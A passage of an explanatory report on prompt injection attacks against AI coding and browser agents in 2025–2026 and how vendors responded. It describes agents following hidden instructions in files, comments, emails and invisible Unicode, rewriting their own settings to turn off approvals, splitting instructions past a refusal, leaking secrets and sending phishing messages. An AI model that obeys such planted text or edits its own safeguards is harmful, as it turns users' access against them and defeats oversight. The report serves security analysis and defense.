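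Amazon Q Developer, an add-on for code editors with more than a million downloads, had a similar weakness. It classed `find`, a command that searches for files, as read-only and ran it without asking. But `find` has an option to run another program on each file it finds, so an attacker could use it to run anything. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) reports the same mistake in three unnamed agent platforms, each of which approved a command that was safe in ordinary use but dangerous with particular options. This is evidence from a separate team that Rehberger had found a common design error, since a list of approved command names does not control what each command does when it runs.

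### Copilot and its own settings

Microsoft's GitHub Copilot can work as an agent inside the company's code editor, VS Code. It asked before running commands, but it could create and change files in the project folder without approval, and it saved the changes immediately. One file in that folder held the editor's settings. Rehberger found an experimental setting there that turned off every confirmation, which programmers call "YOLO mode".

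An attacker could therefore use a permitted action to enable forbidden ones. In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, the agent followed an instruction in a source file comment to add that setting. The change took effect at once, and Copilot ran the attacker's command without the developer's approval. Rehberger made this work on Windows and macOS, and used it to connect a computer to a server from which he could control the computer.

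Rehberger reported the flaw on June 29. Microsoft reproduced it and told him a few weeks later that it was already tracking the problem. It released a fix for the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, on August 12. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) lists the severity as 7.8. Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk had also reported the flaw, so Microsoft would very probably have fixed it without Rehberger's report.

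In a November post reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, Marzuk announced a way around the first fix and said that Microsoft had fixed that as well. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025) gives the second flaw, CVE-2025-64660, a score of 8. Rehberger had warned Microsoft that other files in the project folder could also be used to run code. He recommended that the editor require a person to approve each file change before saving it, as many other editors already did.

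Two other agents could rewrite their own permissions. Kiro kept its list of trusted commands in the project folder, and an injection could expand the list to include every command. Amp, made by Sourcegraph, stored its settings in the user's private folder, which is normally safer, but Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* explains that Amp could write there too. In both products, the attacker could instead add an MCP server, a small program that gives an agent extra tools, and the product would start it immediately. When developers use several agents on one project, one agent can also change another's settings.

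### Instructions in invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each text character, includes invisible "tag" characters that correspond to English letters, digits and punctuation. They have few legitimate uses, such as encoding the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. A language model still receives them as part of its input and may interpret them as ordinary words.

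Suppose a developer asks Jules to deal with a bug report on GitHub in which an attacker has hidden instructions using tag characters. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* says that these instructions can make Jules insert a backdoor into the code or run commands. Reading the report first would not protect the developer, who could not see the instructions.

Rehberger found that Google's Gemini models followed invisible instructions quite reliably. His demonstration also worked several times in Copilot, but he called the technique very unreliable there because models often refused and VS Code usually marked the unusual characters.

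A simple defense against this type of prompt injection is to delete tag characters before the model receives them. Sourcegraph fixed the problem in Amp. Rehberger first reported it to Google in February 2024, but according to his slides, Google had not addressed it in its models or in the API other companies use by December 2025. A filter at Google would have protected every company building on Gemini, but without one, each company had to know about the problem and filter the text itself.

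Invisible characters can also carry data out. In Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, Devin posted a link in Slack with a stolen secret hidden in it. Chat services often load a preview of each link, which would have sent the secret to the attacker automatically. Cognition, which makes Devin, had apparently disabled previews, so the attacker would have needed someone to click the link.

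### The AI Kill Chain

The conference paper from the campaign, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), calls the pattern behind these attacks the "AI Kill Chain". It has three steps, which Rehberger also listed during the campaign:

1. **Prompt injection:** the agent reads text that an attacker wrote.
2. **Confused deputy:** the agent acts on that text with the privileges the user gave it.
3. **Automatic tool invocation:** the surrounding software carries out the action without asking anyone.

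Vendors have the most control over the last step, because ordinary software decides whether to run a command. The attacker used commands Anthropic had already approved in Claude Code, but first had to turn off the approval step in Copilot. Willison's lethal trifecta covers the theft of private data, while the kill chain also covers attacks that steal nothing, such as installing a program that damages files.

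Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* applies the three steps to Devin. Devin had a tool that opened a connection from its machine to the public internet so that a developer could test a website it had built. An attacker's page told Devin to start a web server that shared the machine's files, open the connection, and leak the resulting address through an image. Devin refused when Rehberger put all the instructions on one page but complied when he split them between two. He therefore advised Cognition to require approval outside the chat, so that the safeguard would not depend on the model's judgment.

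For the last post, on August 29, Rehberger built AgentHopper, a demonstration virus that spreads through shared code. When a developer's agent reads the instructions in an infected project, it runs the attacker's program, which copies those instructions into the developer's other projects and uploads the changes. The instructions include separate sections for Copilot, Amp, Amazon Q and Kiro. Rehberger added a manual approval step to keep the virus under control. The vendors had already fixed the flaws he reported in all four products.

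### Who fixed what

The table covers 12 of the 29 posts, with the three about Devin in one row. Dates are in 2025 unless another year appears, and "none named" means Rehberger's account gives no CVE.

| Product | Reported | Published | Response | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | October 2024 | August 1 | No update before publication; fixed by December | None named |
| Codex | June 10 | August 2 | Closed as "Not Applicable" the same day | None named |
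| Cursor | June 30 | August 4 | Resolved July 7; released July 29 | CVE-2025-54132 |
| Amp (settings) | Early July | August 5 | Fixed within days | None named |
| Devin | April 6 | August 6–8 | Acknowledged; later questions unanswered | None named |
| Claude Code | May 26 | August 11 | Fixed June 6 | CVE-2025-55284 |
| GitHub Copilot | June 29 | August 12 | Fixed August 12 | CVE-2025-53773 |
| Google Jules (invisible text) | February 2024, for Bard | August 15 | Gemini models unchanged by December | None named |
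| Amazon Q Developer (`find`) | July 4 | August 19 | Fixed July 17 | Refused |
| Kiro | July 15 | August 26 | Fixed by August 5 | None |

Vendors fixed five of these ten cases within 30 days: Cursor, Amp, Claude Code, Amazon Q and Kiro. Microsoft took 44 days. OpenAI took more than nine months to fix ChatGPT after the report, and Embrace The Red records several unanswered requests for updates in the month before publication. Cognition never answered Rehberger's questions about a fix, OpenAI rejected the Codex report, and Google did not change its models.

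At least four of the other posts also describe flaws that vendors fixed. Two are about Amp, one about the Amazon Q version of the `ping` attack, and one about a file server that Anthropic publishes for use with agents. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) credits the file server flaw to another researcher, Elad Beber.

All five fast fixes were in tools that run on the developer's computer, while Codex, Devin and Jules all run in the cloud. This may be because the local tools were easier to fix. Claude Code and Amazon Q were already supposed to ask before taking dangerous actions, so their makers only had to fix the cases where they didn't. Devin had unrestricted internet access and worked largely unsupervised, and limiting either would have made it less useful. Willison called some of these systems "insecure as designed".

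These numbers cannot give a rate for the industry, because Rehberger chose the products and the flaws, and a campaign meant to expose silent vendors has a reason to include them. Counting posts instead of cases would also count Cognition's silence three times. Piao, Li and Woods studied a much broader sample of 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, but they looked at disclosure policies, which may differ from what a company does with a particular report. A fast fix may also be incomplete. Cursor stopped the leak through diagram images described in Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE*, but an October record, GCVE (2025), describes a leak by the same route in version 1.6 and earlier.

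Six of the seven fixes in the table were ready by the day Rehberger published, so his posts did not cause them, although some vendors may have worked faster because they expected a post. Publication had a clearer effect on what customers were told. In Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*, Rehberger says that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, asked him to wait four weeks while it arranged a CVE. The day before he published, AWS decided against one because the attack "first requires system compromise". Rehberger did not understand this reason, since his attack needed only a file that the agent would read.

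On October 7 AWS issued a security bulletin about Amazon Q and Kiro, still without a CVE. The copy at OffSeq (2025) opens by naming Rehberger's blog posts and the Month of AI Bugs. In it, AWS tells customers to update and explains that the new versions require a developer's explicit confirmation for the actions he had exploited. AWS had fixed both products weeks before the first of these posts appeared, so the bulletin's opening is good evidence that his posts led AWS to inform customers.

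### Who should carry the risk

More broadly, Rehberger complains that vendors now treat insecure design as normal and have passed the responsibility to users. *Agentic ProbLLMs* warns of a "normalization of deviance", a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. NASA staff had seen damage to the shuttle's seals on earlier flights and came to accept it because those flights returned safely. Rehberger argues that companies similarly know prompt injection works but release agents that depend on the model to resist it, and that each release without a disaster makes the next one seem acceptable.

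Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* contrasts two ways of building agents. Some companies start with a few functions and a person approving each important action, and then expand. The post calls Claude Code a great example of this approach. Other companies give the agent access to everything and hope for the best. This difference and the fast fixes weaken the complaint against the industry as a whole. The complaint applies much better to Cognition's silence and Google's handling of invisible text.

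Vendors reply that they give users the means to protect themselves. OpenAI turned Codex's internet access off by default, warned users about turning it on, and let them choose which sites it could reach. Rehberger praised these controls in Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*, but his attack used a ready-made list of 71 domains that OpenAI offered for installing common software. One belonged to Microsoft's cloud service, where anyone can rent a machine with an address under that domain, and he rented one and used it to control Codex.

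Rehberger's complaint about shifted responsibility is persuasive in this case. A user who gives an agent full internet access after a clear warning has accepted a risk, but one who picks OpenAI's own short list has reason to think OpenAI checked it. That user cannot easily know that strangers can obtain addresses that the list allows, and OpenAI was in a better position to find this out.

Google gave a similar answer about Gemini CLI, its coding agent for the command line. The security company Tracebit had found that an attacker could add hidden commands after one the user had approved. Google fixed this in four weeks. It told SC Media that it offered several kinds of sandbox (an environment that limits what a program can reach) and showed a permanent red warning to anyone who chose not to use one. Kiro's maker could not say that users had made such a choice, because Embrace The Red's *AWS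 Kiro* describes Kiro changing its own security settings without asking.

Anthropic also relied on supervision in a later case, in which Rehberger got Claude to upload a user's files to his own Anthropic account. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* reports that Anthropic advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. The company first classed Rehberger's report as a safety issue and later accepted that its bug bounty covered such leaks.

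Michael Stepankin, a researcher at GitHub, defended approval prompts on practical grounds. In tests he described on GitHub's blog, reported by The Stack, even the most resistant model could be tricked reliably, so people had to keep monitoring what agents did. But 0DIN, which studies attacks on AI products, found that Cursor's repeated requests encouraged users to approve a very broad type of command once, after which the agent could do almost anything without asking. Few testers in Anthropic's later study refused a dangerous command, which also suggests that a vendor cannot rely on approval alone.

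### The same attacks in 2026

Vendors have closed the specific attack routes in the best-documented cases, but researchers keep finding similar ones. Claude Code again had an approved list that was too broad. Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code* says it could fetch any page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without asking permission. Anyone can publish on Hugging Face, so an attacker could use a page there to get data out. The flaw affected versions before 2.1.163.

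Settings files also remain a problem. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) showed that a malicious project could run commands through Claude Code's configuration and steal the developer's Anthropic access key. The victim only had to download the project and open it. The security company Cymulate found that injected text could make agents change their own configuration and then run commands, as Copilot had done. In a related flaw, an agent on Windows runs a program the attacker has left in the project folder. Cymulate's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists Cursor's command-line tool, Kiro, the Codex desktop app, Gemini CLI and Copilot's command-line tool among the products affected by at least one of these flaws.

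In response to one report, GitHub confirmed that an injection could make the Copilot command-line tool download and run malware without approval. But it called this a known issue without significant security risk and said it might make the tool stricter later, according to sarelta in *GitHub Copilot CLI Vulnerabilities Allow Remote Code Execution and Malware Download*.

Google's Antigravity, released in November 2025, shows how flaws can pass between companies. Google based it on Windsurf, and Rehberger found that it had inherited problems he had already reported in Windsurf. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes several ways to leak data from the IDE. Rehberger also found that Antigravity followed invisible instructions.

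Sandboxes are the most substantial design change because they limit the damage even when an injection succeeds. Claude Code can now send all its network traffic through a checkpoint that blocks unapproved addresses. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes this checkpoint and a way around it. Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude’s Sandbox* found that name lookups still got out of Claude's separate environment for running code before the network restrictions applied.

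Devin seems to have changed least. Adversa AI's *Devin Agent Security Risks*, an August 2026 assessment of Devin's documented default settings, found no filter for injected instructions and no approval step for actions. Devin hid secrets in its chat display but could still send them out through the browser or the command line. Adversa AI sells security services, so it has an interest in finding risks, but its findings match what Rehberger reported to Cognition in April 2025.

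In *Coding Agent Security*, a review from the same month, Ken Huang compares incidents since early 2025 and concludes that vendors now patch some flaws within weeks of a report. He attributes this more to researchers' attention than to safer design. Willison described an attack that approval lists and automatic checks might both miss. A project's instructions tell the agent to install a helper program before running the tests, as many legitimate projects do, and the helper steals the data. He wrote that he did not see how any automatic mode could prevent this, and would rather run agents where they had no access to sensitive data or harmful tools.

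## 2025 and 2026: browser agents and the warnings attached to them

Coding agents mostly serve programmers, but anyone who shops, banks or reads email online might use a browser agent. It opens pages, clicks and types in a browser where the user is already signed in to private accounts, and much of what it reads comes from strangers. It therefore has all three elements of the lethal trifecta almost by definition. Anthropic, OpenAI and the AI search company Perplexity all released browser agents in 2025.

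### Comet and a Reddit comment

Perplexity's browser, Comet, had a button for summarizing the page on screen. Brave, which makes a competing browser, examined Comet while developing a browsing agent of its own. Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet gave its model part of the page without separating that text from the user's request.

In their demonstration, the attacker posts a comment on the discussion site Reddit and hides instructions in it behind a spoiler tag, which conceals text until a reader clicks on it. A user opens the page and presses the summary button. Comet then does the following:

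1. It opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads the email address.
2. It starts a new login to Perplexity with that address, using a variant of the site's web address where the existing login does not apply. Perplexity emails the user a one-time password.
3. It opens Gmail, where the user is already signed in, and reads the password.
4. It posts the email address and the password as a reply to the Reddit comment.

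The attacker reads the reply and takes over the account. The same-origin policy, a browser rule that confines a page's code to its own site, normally prevents one site from reading another. It did not stop this attack because the agent visited each site in turn with the user's own logins, as the user could have done. The attacker needed only a Reddit account, not a website.

Brave reported the flaw on July 25, 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it and released a first fix within two days, but Brave found the next day that the fix was incomplete. On August 11, Brave gave a week's notice that it would publish the flaw. A test on August 13 suggested the flaw was gone, and Brave published on August 20. It then tested again, found that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack, and sent a new report.

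Perplexity's head of communications told the press, "This vulnerability is fixed." According to PPC Land, the company added that it had a robust bounty program and had worked directly with Brave on the fix. The two accounts are compatible if Perplexity closed the demonstrated route and left similar ones open. Brave's private report very likely prompted the first fix, since Perplexity released it so soon afterwards.

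Brave proposed that the browser keep the user's request separate from page content, check each planned action against that request, ask the user before sensitive actions such as sending email, and keep agentic browsing apart from ordinary browsing. Chaikin and Sahib point out that a browser doesn't need access to the user's email to summarize a Reddit page.

Brave competes with Comet and had an interest in finding fault with it, but it soon found similar problems in another AI browser, Fellou. In October it reported that Comet could follow text hidden in an image when the user took a screenshot, and that Fellou could follow a page's instructions as soon as it opened the page. Willison's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* quotes Brave's conclusion that the problem was "a systemic challenge" for AI browsers as a whole.

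Perplexity rejected a report from the security company SquareX about its Comet browser. SquareX said the perplexity.ai website could trigger a powerful function in one of Comet's built-in extensions, so anyone who broke into the website could reach users' devices. In TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims*, a spokesperson called this "entirely false". Perplexity said reproducing the attack required a person to turn on developer mode and do the work by hand.

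### Claude for Chrome and its attack rates

By August 26, six days after Brave's post, Anthropic had announced an extension that let Claude act in Chrome. It offered the extension to only 1,000 Max plan subscribers. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* says that some vulnerabilities still had to be fixed before a general release, and gives the results of the company's own test attacks.

Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. In one, an email posing as a message from the user's employer said that emails had to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and that no confirmation was necessary, and Claude deleted the user's emails. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defenses and 11.2% of the time with them. Anthropic ran all these tests in the extension's autonomous mode, in which Claude takes most actions without asking for approval. In a separate test of four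 browser-specific attack types, including form fields that only an agent would see, the defenses reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

The defenses included new standing instructions for the model, classifiers to detect suspicious text, and a block on whole categories of websites, such as financial services. Users could also choose which sites Claude could visit, and by default it asked for permission before taking high-risk actions such as making purchases.

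Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". Every test case contained an attack and nobody was there to refuse an action, so the figure does not mean that one browsing session in nine would go wrong. But an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people, so even a much lower rate would produce many victims.

Anthropic published further results as it opened the extension to more people. The table compares the main ones with those from the pilot.

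| Published | Attacks | Model | Before safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Not named | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026, at general release | Stronger attacks from professional testers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| 2026, at general release | The same stronger attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

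The November attacker was a program that tried and combined techniques already known to work. When it attacked an older model, Sonnet 4, the original defenses lowered its success rate only from 13.8% to 10.7%, while the improved defenses lowered it to 2.0%. Anthropic said the improvements had informed its decision to offer the extension to all Max subscribers, but warned that even a 1% rate "represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent was immune.

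By the general release, no attack in the original test succeeded against Anthropic's newest models, so the company replaced the test. Against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards available in November 2025, attacks succeeded 1.4% of the time in the original test and 16.7% in the replacement. The tests are not directly comparable, but the gap shows how much a published rate depends on who designs the attacks. The same applies to the Anthropic safety guide's figure of less than 0.08% for Opus 4.8, which comes from internal tests using known techniques.

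Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that, with all safeguards on, the new test found no successful attacks against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and a 0.3% attack success rate against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. The extension, now renamed Claude in Chrome, is available on every paid plan. By default, Claude now approves actions it judges safe instead of asking the user, and a classifier checks each action against the user's request. Claude Code's automatic mode, which Rehberger attacked successfully in August 2026, uses the same mechanism.

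This is the clearest case among browser agents of a company tying its release to test results. Anthropic limited access while attack success rates were high and widened it as they fell. But most of the evidence came from its own staff and testers it engaged. Brave's post probably didn't cause the small pilot, because Anthropic could hardly have built its tests and defenses in the six days between them.

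### The first week of ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI released its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, on October 21, 2025. Anyone with a Mac and a ChatGPT account could use it, including people on the free plan, according to OpenAI's launch post. Agent mode, in which ChatGPT browses on its own, was a preview for Plus, Pro and Business customers. That was a far wider release than Anthropic's pilot.

Within hours, users on X began posting attacks against Atlas. One user, P1njc70r, hid words in a Google Doc that made Atlas answer "Trust No AI", Futurism reported. Another showed that a button on a web page could secretly copy a malicious link to the user's clipboard when the agent clicked it. A user who later pastes the link into the address bar may land on a fake login page and give away a password. *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) describes this demonstration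 and notes that Brave published its second report on AI browsers the same day.

On October 22, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, responded on X that "prompt injection remains a frontier, unsolved security problem" and that attackers would spend significant time and resources on it. OpenAI had tested the product before launch by attacking it, trained the model to ignore malicious instructions, and built systems to detect and block attacks. When Fortune asked for comment, OpenAI referred it to Stuckey's post.

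Stuckey also described two protections for users. In logged-out mode, the agent browsed without access to the user's accounts. Stuckey recommended this mode for any task that did not need those accounts, and advised using logged-in mode only for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. On sensitive sites, Watch Mode required the user to keep the agent's tab open and watch, and the agent would pause if the user switched away.

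Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, praised the logged-out mode but could not get Watch Mode to work. When he tried it on GitHub and an online bank, Atlas kept navigating on both sites after he switched to another application. This was one person's quick test, and OpenAI may not have classed those pages as sensitive, but a user who had read Stuckey's description would probably have expected a bank to count as sensitive. Willison also objected that logged-in mode left security decisions to users, which he called "an unfair burden".

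On October 24, the security company NeuralTrust reported a flaw in the Atlas address bar, which accepted both web addresses and requests to the agent. An attacker could write instructions that looked like a web address but were not a valid one. The Hacker News' *ChatGPT Atlas Browser Can Be Tricked by Fake URLs* (2025) explains that if a user pasted them in, Atlas treated them as the user's own request. This was partly an ordinary software problem, because a program can reject an invalid address without using a model to interpret it.

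### What Atlas had from the start

OpenAI built logged-out mode and Watch Mode into Atlas before launch, so the attacks posted during launch week cannot have prompted either feature. Nor can those attacks have prompted the other limits listed on OpenAI's help page at launch, which barred the agent from downloading files, running code in the browser, installing extensions, or using saved passwords and autofill.

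Earlier work by outsiders may have had some influence on Atlas. Sahib, in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, writes that OpenAI "implemented several of our security recommendations" in the browser. Two months earlier, Brave had publicly recommended asking users to confirm sensitive actions and separating agentic from ordinary browsing, and Atlas had versions of both. But Sahib does not say there how he knows that OpenAI took them from Brave. Willison notes that ChatGPT's agent, released in July, already offered something similar to logged-out mode, so that protection, at least, probably did not depend on Brave's August post.

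### OpenAI builds its own attacker

The main documented change to the agent came in December, when OpenAI gave all Atlas users a retrained model and strengthened the safeguards around it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published on December 22, says a new class of attacks found by the company's own automated system prompted the update.

The system is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack the browser agent. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes the successful behavior more likely. The process works like this:

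1. The attacking model writes a possible injection, such as the text of an email.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on a task in which it encounters that text.
3. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacking model uses the record to revise the injection and tries again, several times, before choosing a final version.
5. Training rewards the attacking model when its attack succeeds.
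6. OpenAI trains a new version of the browser agent against the attacks that worked, and uses the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards.

The record in step 3 matters because many attacks need tens or even hundreds of actions by the agent, and a report that an attempt had failed would not show which of them went wrong. OpenAI's own attacker also has information that a criminal would lack, because OpenAI keeps the agent's full reasoning from outsiders.

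In one attack the system found, a malicious email sits in the user's inbox. When the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and follows its instructions to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. After the update, Atlas detected the injection and prompted the user for instructions.

OpenAI wrote that its attacker had found strategies that appeared neither in its human testing nor in outside reports. This is direct evidence against the idea that the October demonstrations caused the update. OpenAI had an interest in presenting the work as its own initiative, and two months of public criticism may have made the work more urgent. But the company says it was hardening the agent long before launch, and nothing in the public record connects the retraining to a particular outside exploit.

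It is also hard to tell how much the update helped, because OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, gave no success rate for attacks before or after it. In Nolan (2025), *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security said that such testing could catch obvious failures without changing the underlying problem. He wanted clearer boundaries on what these systems may do and whose instructions they follow.

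### Zenity's attack on Atlas

Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, reported two successful attacks on Atlas to OpenAI on January 11, 2026. It published them in August, at the time of the Black Hat security conference. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* calls Atlas the most hardened agentic browser the company had tested.

Both attacks began with a comment under a popular post on X. A user asked Atlas to do something ordinary, such as sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread, and the comment directed the agent to Zenity's website. The site presented the attacker's tasks as steps in the sign-up. Zenity calls this technique "intent collision", because the agent combines the user's goal and the attacker's into one plan. In the first attack, Atlas used the victim's WhatsApp account to send phishing messages to all of their contacts.

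Zenity had to get past four defenses. The first, a filter for malicious pages, checked only the part on screen, so it could miss a pattern spread over a long page. The second, a filter for injected instructions, worked less well in languages other than English. The third checked whether the user really wanted to act on a sensitive site, and a more convincing story was enough to pass it. The fourth was OpenAI's standing instructions, which required the model to ask the user before sending a message, but the attacker's text claimed that the user had already agreed.

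All four were judgments by a model, but the second attack, which used Amazon, ran into a limit set in ordinary code. Atlas filled a cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's, but Zenity could not get it to press the final purchase button, even after days of work. Zenity instead had Atlas ask Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the order, and Rufus did. The limit stopped Atlas from completing the purchase itself, but not from asking another program to do it.

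OpenAI acknowledged the report on February 17 and described "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments". Zenity said in August that there was still no patch and that this was understandable, since the agent exists to read content and act on it. But in the same post, Zenity called for more limits in code. Without first solving prompt injection, OpenAI could have made the browser itself get the user's confirmation before sending any message, just as it had blocked the purchase button.

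### Two kinds of flaw in Claude's extension

On December 27, 2025, Zenity reported an attack on Claude in Chrome. The victim asked Claude to summarize recent emails, one of which contained hidden instructions to use a tool that runs code on web pages. Claude refused to run code that looked harmful, so Zenity put the harmful part in an outside software package and wrote the instructions so that loading it looked like part of a routine task.

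The code ran with the victim's logins. It could copy the inbox, share every file in the victim's Google Drive with the attacker, and collect login codes from new emails. Zenity used those codes to take over accounts on Slack, X and Claude.ai. According to Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, the code tool also worked in the "ask before acting" mode, because running it did not require approval for the website. The Google Drive attack did require the user to approve a plan, but the plan looked reasonable.

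Anthropic closed the report on January 27 as "Informative", a label for reports that a company finds useful but does not think it needs to fix. HackerOne, which handles Anthropic's vulnerability reports, had already closed a second submission about the account takeovers as a duplicate, and Anthropic ruled that submission ineligible for its disclosure program. Zenity wrote in August that the vulnerabilities still existed. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also describes both companies' products as unpatched.

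Zenity's post gives no success rate, so it offers little evidence of how reliably the attack worked. It also doesn't contradict Anthropic's low rates for later models. Zenity filed its reports when Opus 4.5 was new, and Anthropic later found in a stronger test that about one in six attacks succeeded against that model and its safeguards.

In late April 2026 the security company LayerX found another flaw in the Claude for Chrome extension, which it called ClaudeBleed. The flaw did not involve the model. The extension trusted anything that came from a claude.ai page without checking which program had sent it, so another browser extension able to run code on that page could give Claude instructions. Anthropic responded in May by restricting outside requests to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc or calendar.

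Manifold Security then found that another extension could still start any of the nine by imitating a mouse click. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a program, but Claude's extension did not check. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had restricted which requests could be made without restricting who could make them. Manifold scored the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode, where the user still had to approve the task, and 9.6 if the user had turned approvals off.

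Manifold reported this on May 21, along with a way of opening Claude's side panel with approvals already off. Anthropic acknowledged both reports the next day and then closed them. It said it was already tracking the click problem under ClaudeBleed, which "remains open pending a complete fix". It considered the side panel issue harmless because only the extension could open the panel that way, for tasks the user had chosen to run unattended. Manifold agreed that nobody could exploit this issue remotely at the time, but warned that a future bug could make it dangerous.

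The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the version that Anthropic released on July 7, eight releases after the one Manifold had reported on, and found both weaknesses still there. It found no public identifier or advisory for either. Manifold said that adding a single line would reject false clicks, so the usual defense for leaving an injection flaw open, that nobody knows how to fix it, does not apply here. Anthropic may have wanted one complete repair instead of several partial ones, but users who had turned approvals off were exposed in the meantime.

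### More attacks and the end of Atlas

Researchers attacked several other browser agents in 2026. In March, SiliconANGLE's *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers* (2026) described attacks that could make Comet leak files from the user's computer and take over a password manager. In June, LayerX tricked Atlas, Comet and other browsers into leaking login details (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). In July, *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) covered a test of seven popular AI browsers, four of which could be made to reveal personal data.

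Zenity's August talk covered products from Google and Microsoft as well as the three companies already discussed, according to OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026). That range makes it hard to blame the problem on one careless company. The products may not have been equally exposed, though, since Zenity needed far more work to get through Atlas than through Comet.

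Atlas stopped working on August 9, 2026, four days after Zenity published its attacks, but OpenAI had announced the closure a month earlier. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, describes the closure as part of a plan to cut side projects and move agentic browsing into one desktop application. In an earlier memo about merging the company's apps, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo said that having so many was slowing development (iClarified, 2026).

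The replacement also makes it unlikely that OpenAI withdrew Atlas for security reasons. OpenAI directs former Atlas users to a ChatGPT desktop app for "more capable" agentic work, with support for downloads and account logins. Its Chrome extension can use the accounts a person has already signed in to, according to 9to5Mac. OpenAI dropped the Atlas name and the separate browser but kept, and in some respects extended, the kind of access that made the attacks possible.

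Restrictions are still available, including OpenAI's Lockdown Mode. Companies using Claude in Chrome can limit it to approved websites, and individual users can turn off automatic approval. But users have to choose these settings, and Anthropic's default now involves fewer human approvals than in the pilot.

### Is prompt injection like an online scam?

In its December 2025 post, OpenAI compared prompt injection to "scams and social engineering on the web" and said that neither was likely to be fully solved. Anthropic had compared prompt injection to phishing in August. Stuckey compared it to computer viruses and said it was important for everyone to understand responsible usage.

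The comparison is right about how long the problem may last. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which does not sell a browser agent, reached much the same view. The comparison also fits the attacks. Zenity got Atlas to send messages by inventing a plausible story and a reason to skip the usual confirmation, much as a scammer might deceive a new employee.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* argues that comparing prompt injection to phishing shifts responsibility to users. People can learn to resist phishing, which exploits human weaknesses such as inattention, but prompt injection exploits a technical weakness in the model, so OpenAI has to find the solution. The article also argues that the comparison makes it seem acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

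This objection is too strong as a criticism of OpenAI's whole response. The same post describes an expensive effort to retrain the agent, and OpenAI can protect every user at once, which no campaign against phishing can do. But the objection is persuasive as a criticism of the advice that came with the comparison. A person who receives a phishing email may notice something odd, whereas in the attacks on Comet and Claude, the user asked for a summary and never saw the injected instructions.

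One of OpenAI's three main pieces of advice to users was to give the agent specific tasks and avoid broad requests, such as handling all their email. That reduces the agent's freedom, but Zenity's victims did make specific requests, for a newsletter subscription and a summary of recent messages. OpenAI said this precaution would not eliminate the risk.

Another piece of advice was to review confirmation requests carefully. This helps only if the agent asks for confirmation, and Atlas could skip that step when the attacker's text said the user had agreed. People also get used to approving requests. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* repeats Zenity's warning about this, which is consistent with how rarely users refused requests in Anthropic's study of its coding agent.

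The advice to use logged-out mode is much better, because it works even if neither the user nor the model recognizes an attack. An agent without access to Gmail cannot leak the inbox. But the user loses most of what a browser agent offers over a chatbot with web search, including help with email and shopping.

The comparison with scams can also support a larger role for companies. Banks warn customers about fraud, but they also cap transfers and hold suspicious payments, so a deceived customer may not lose everything. OpenAI put a similar limit on the purchase button in Atlas. For WhatsApp messages, OpenAI relied on an instruction to the model, which Zenity's text overrode.

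## 2026: flaws fixed without public notice

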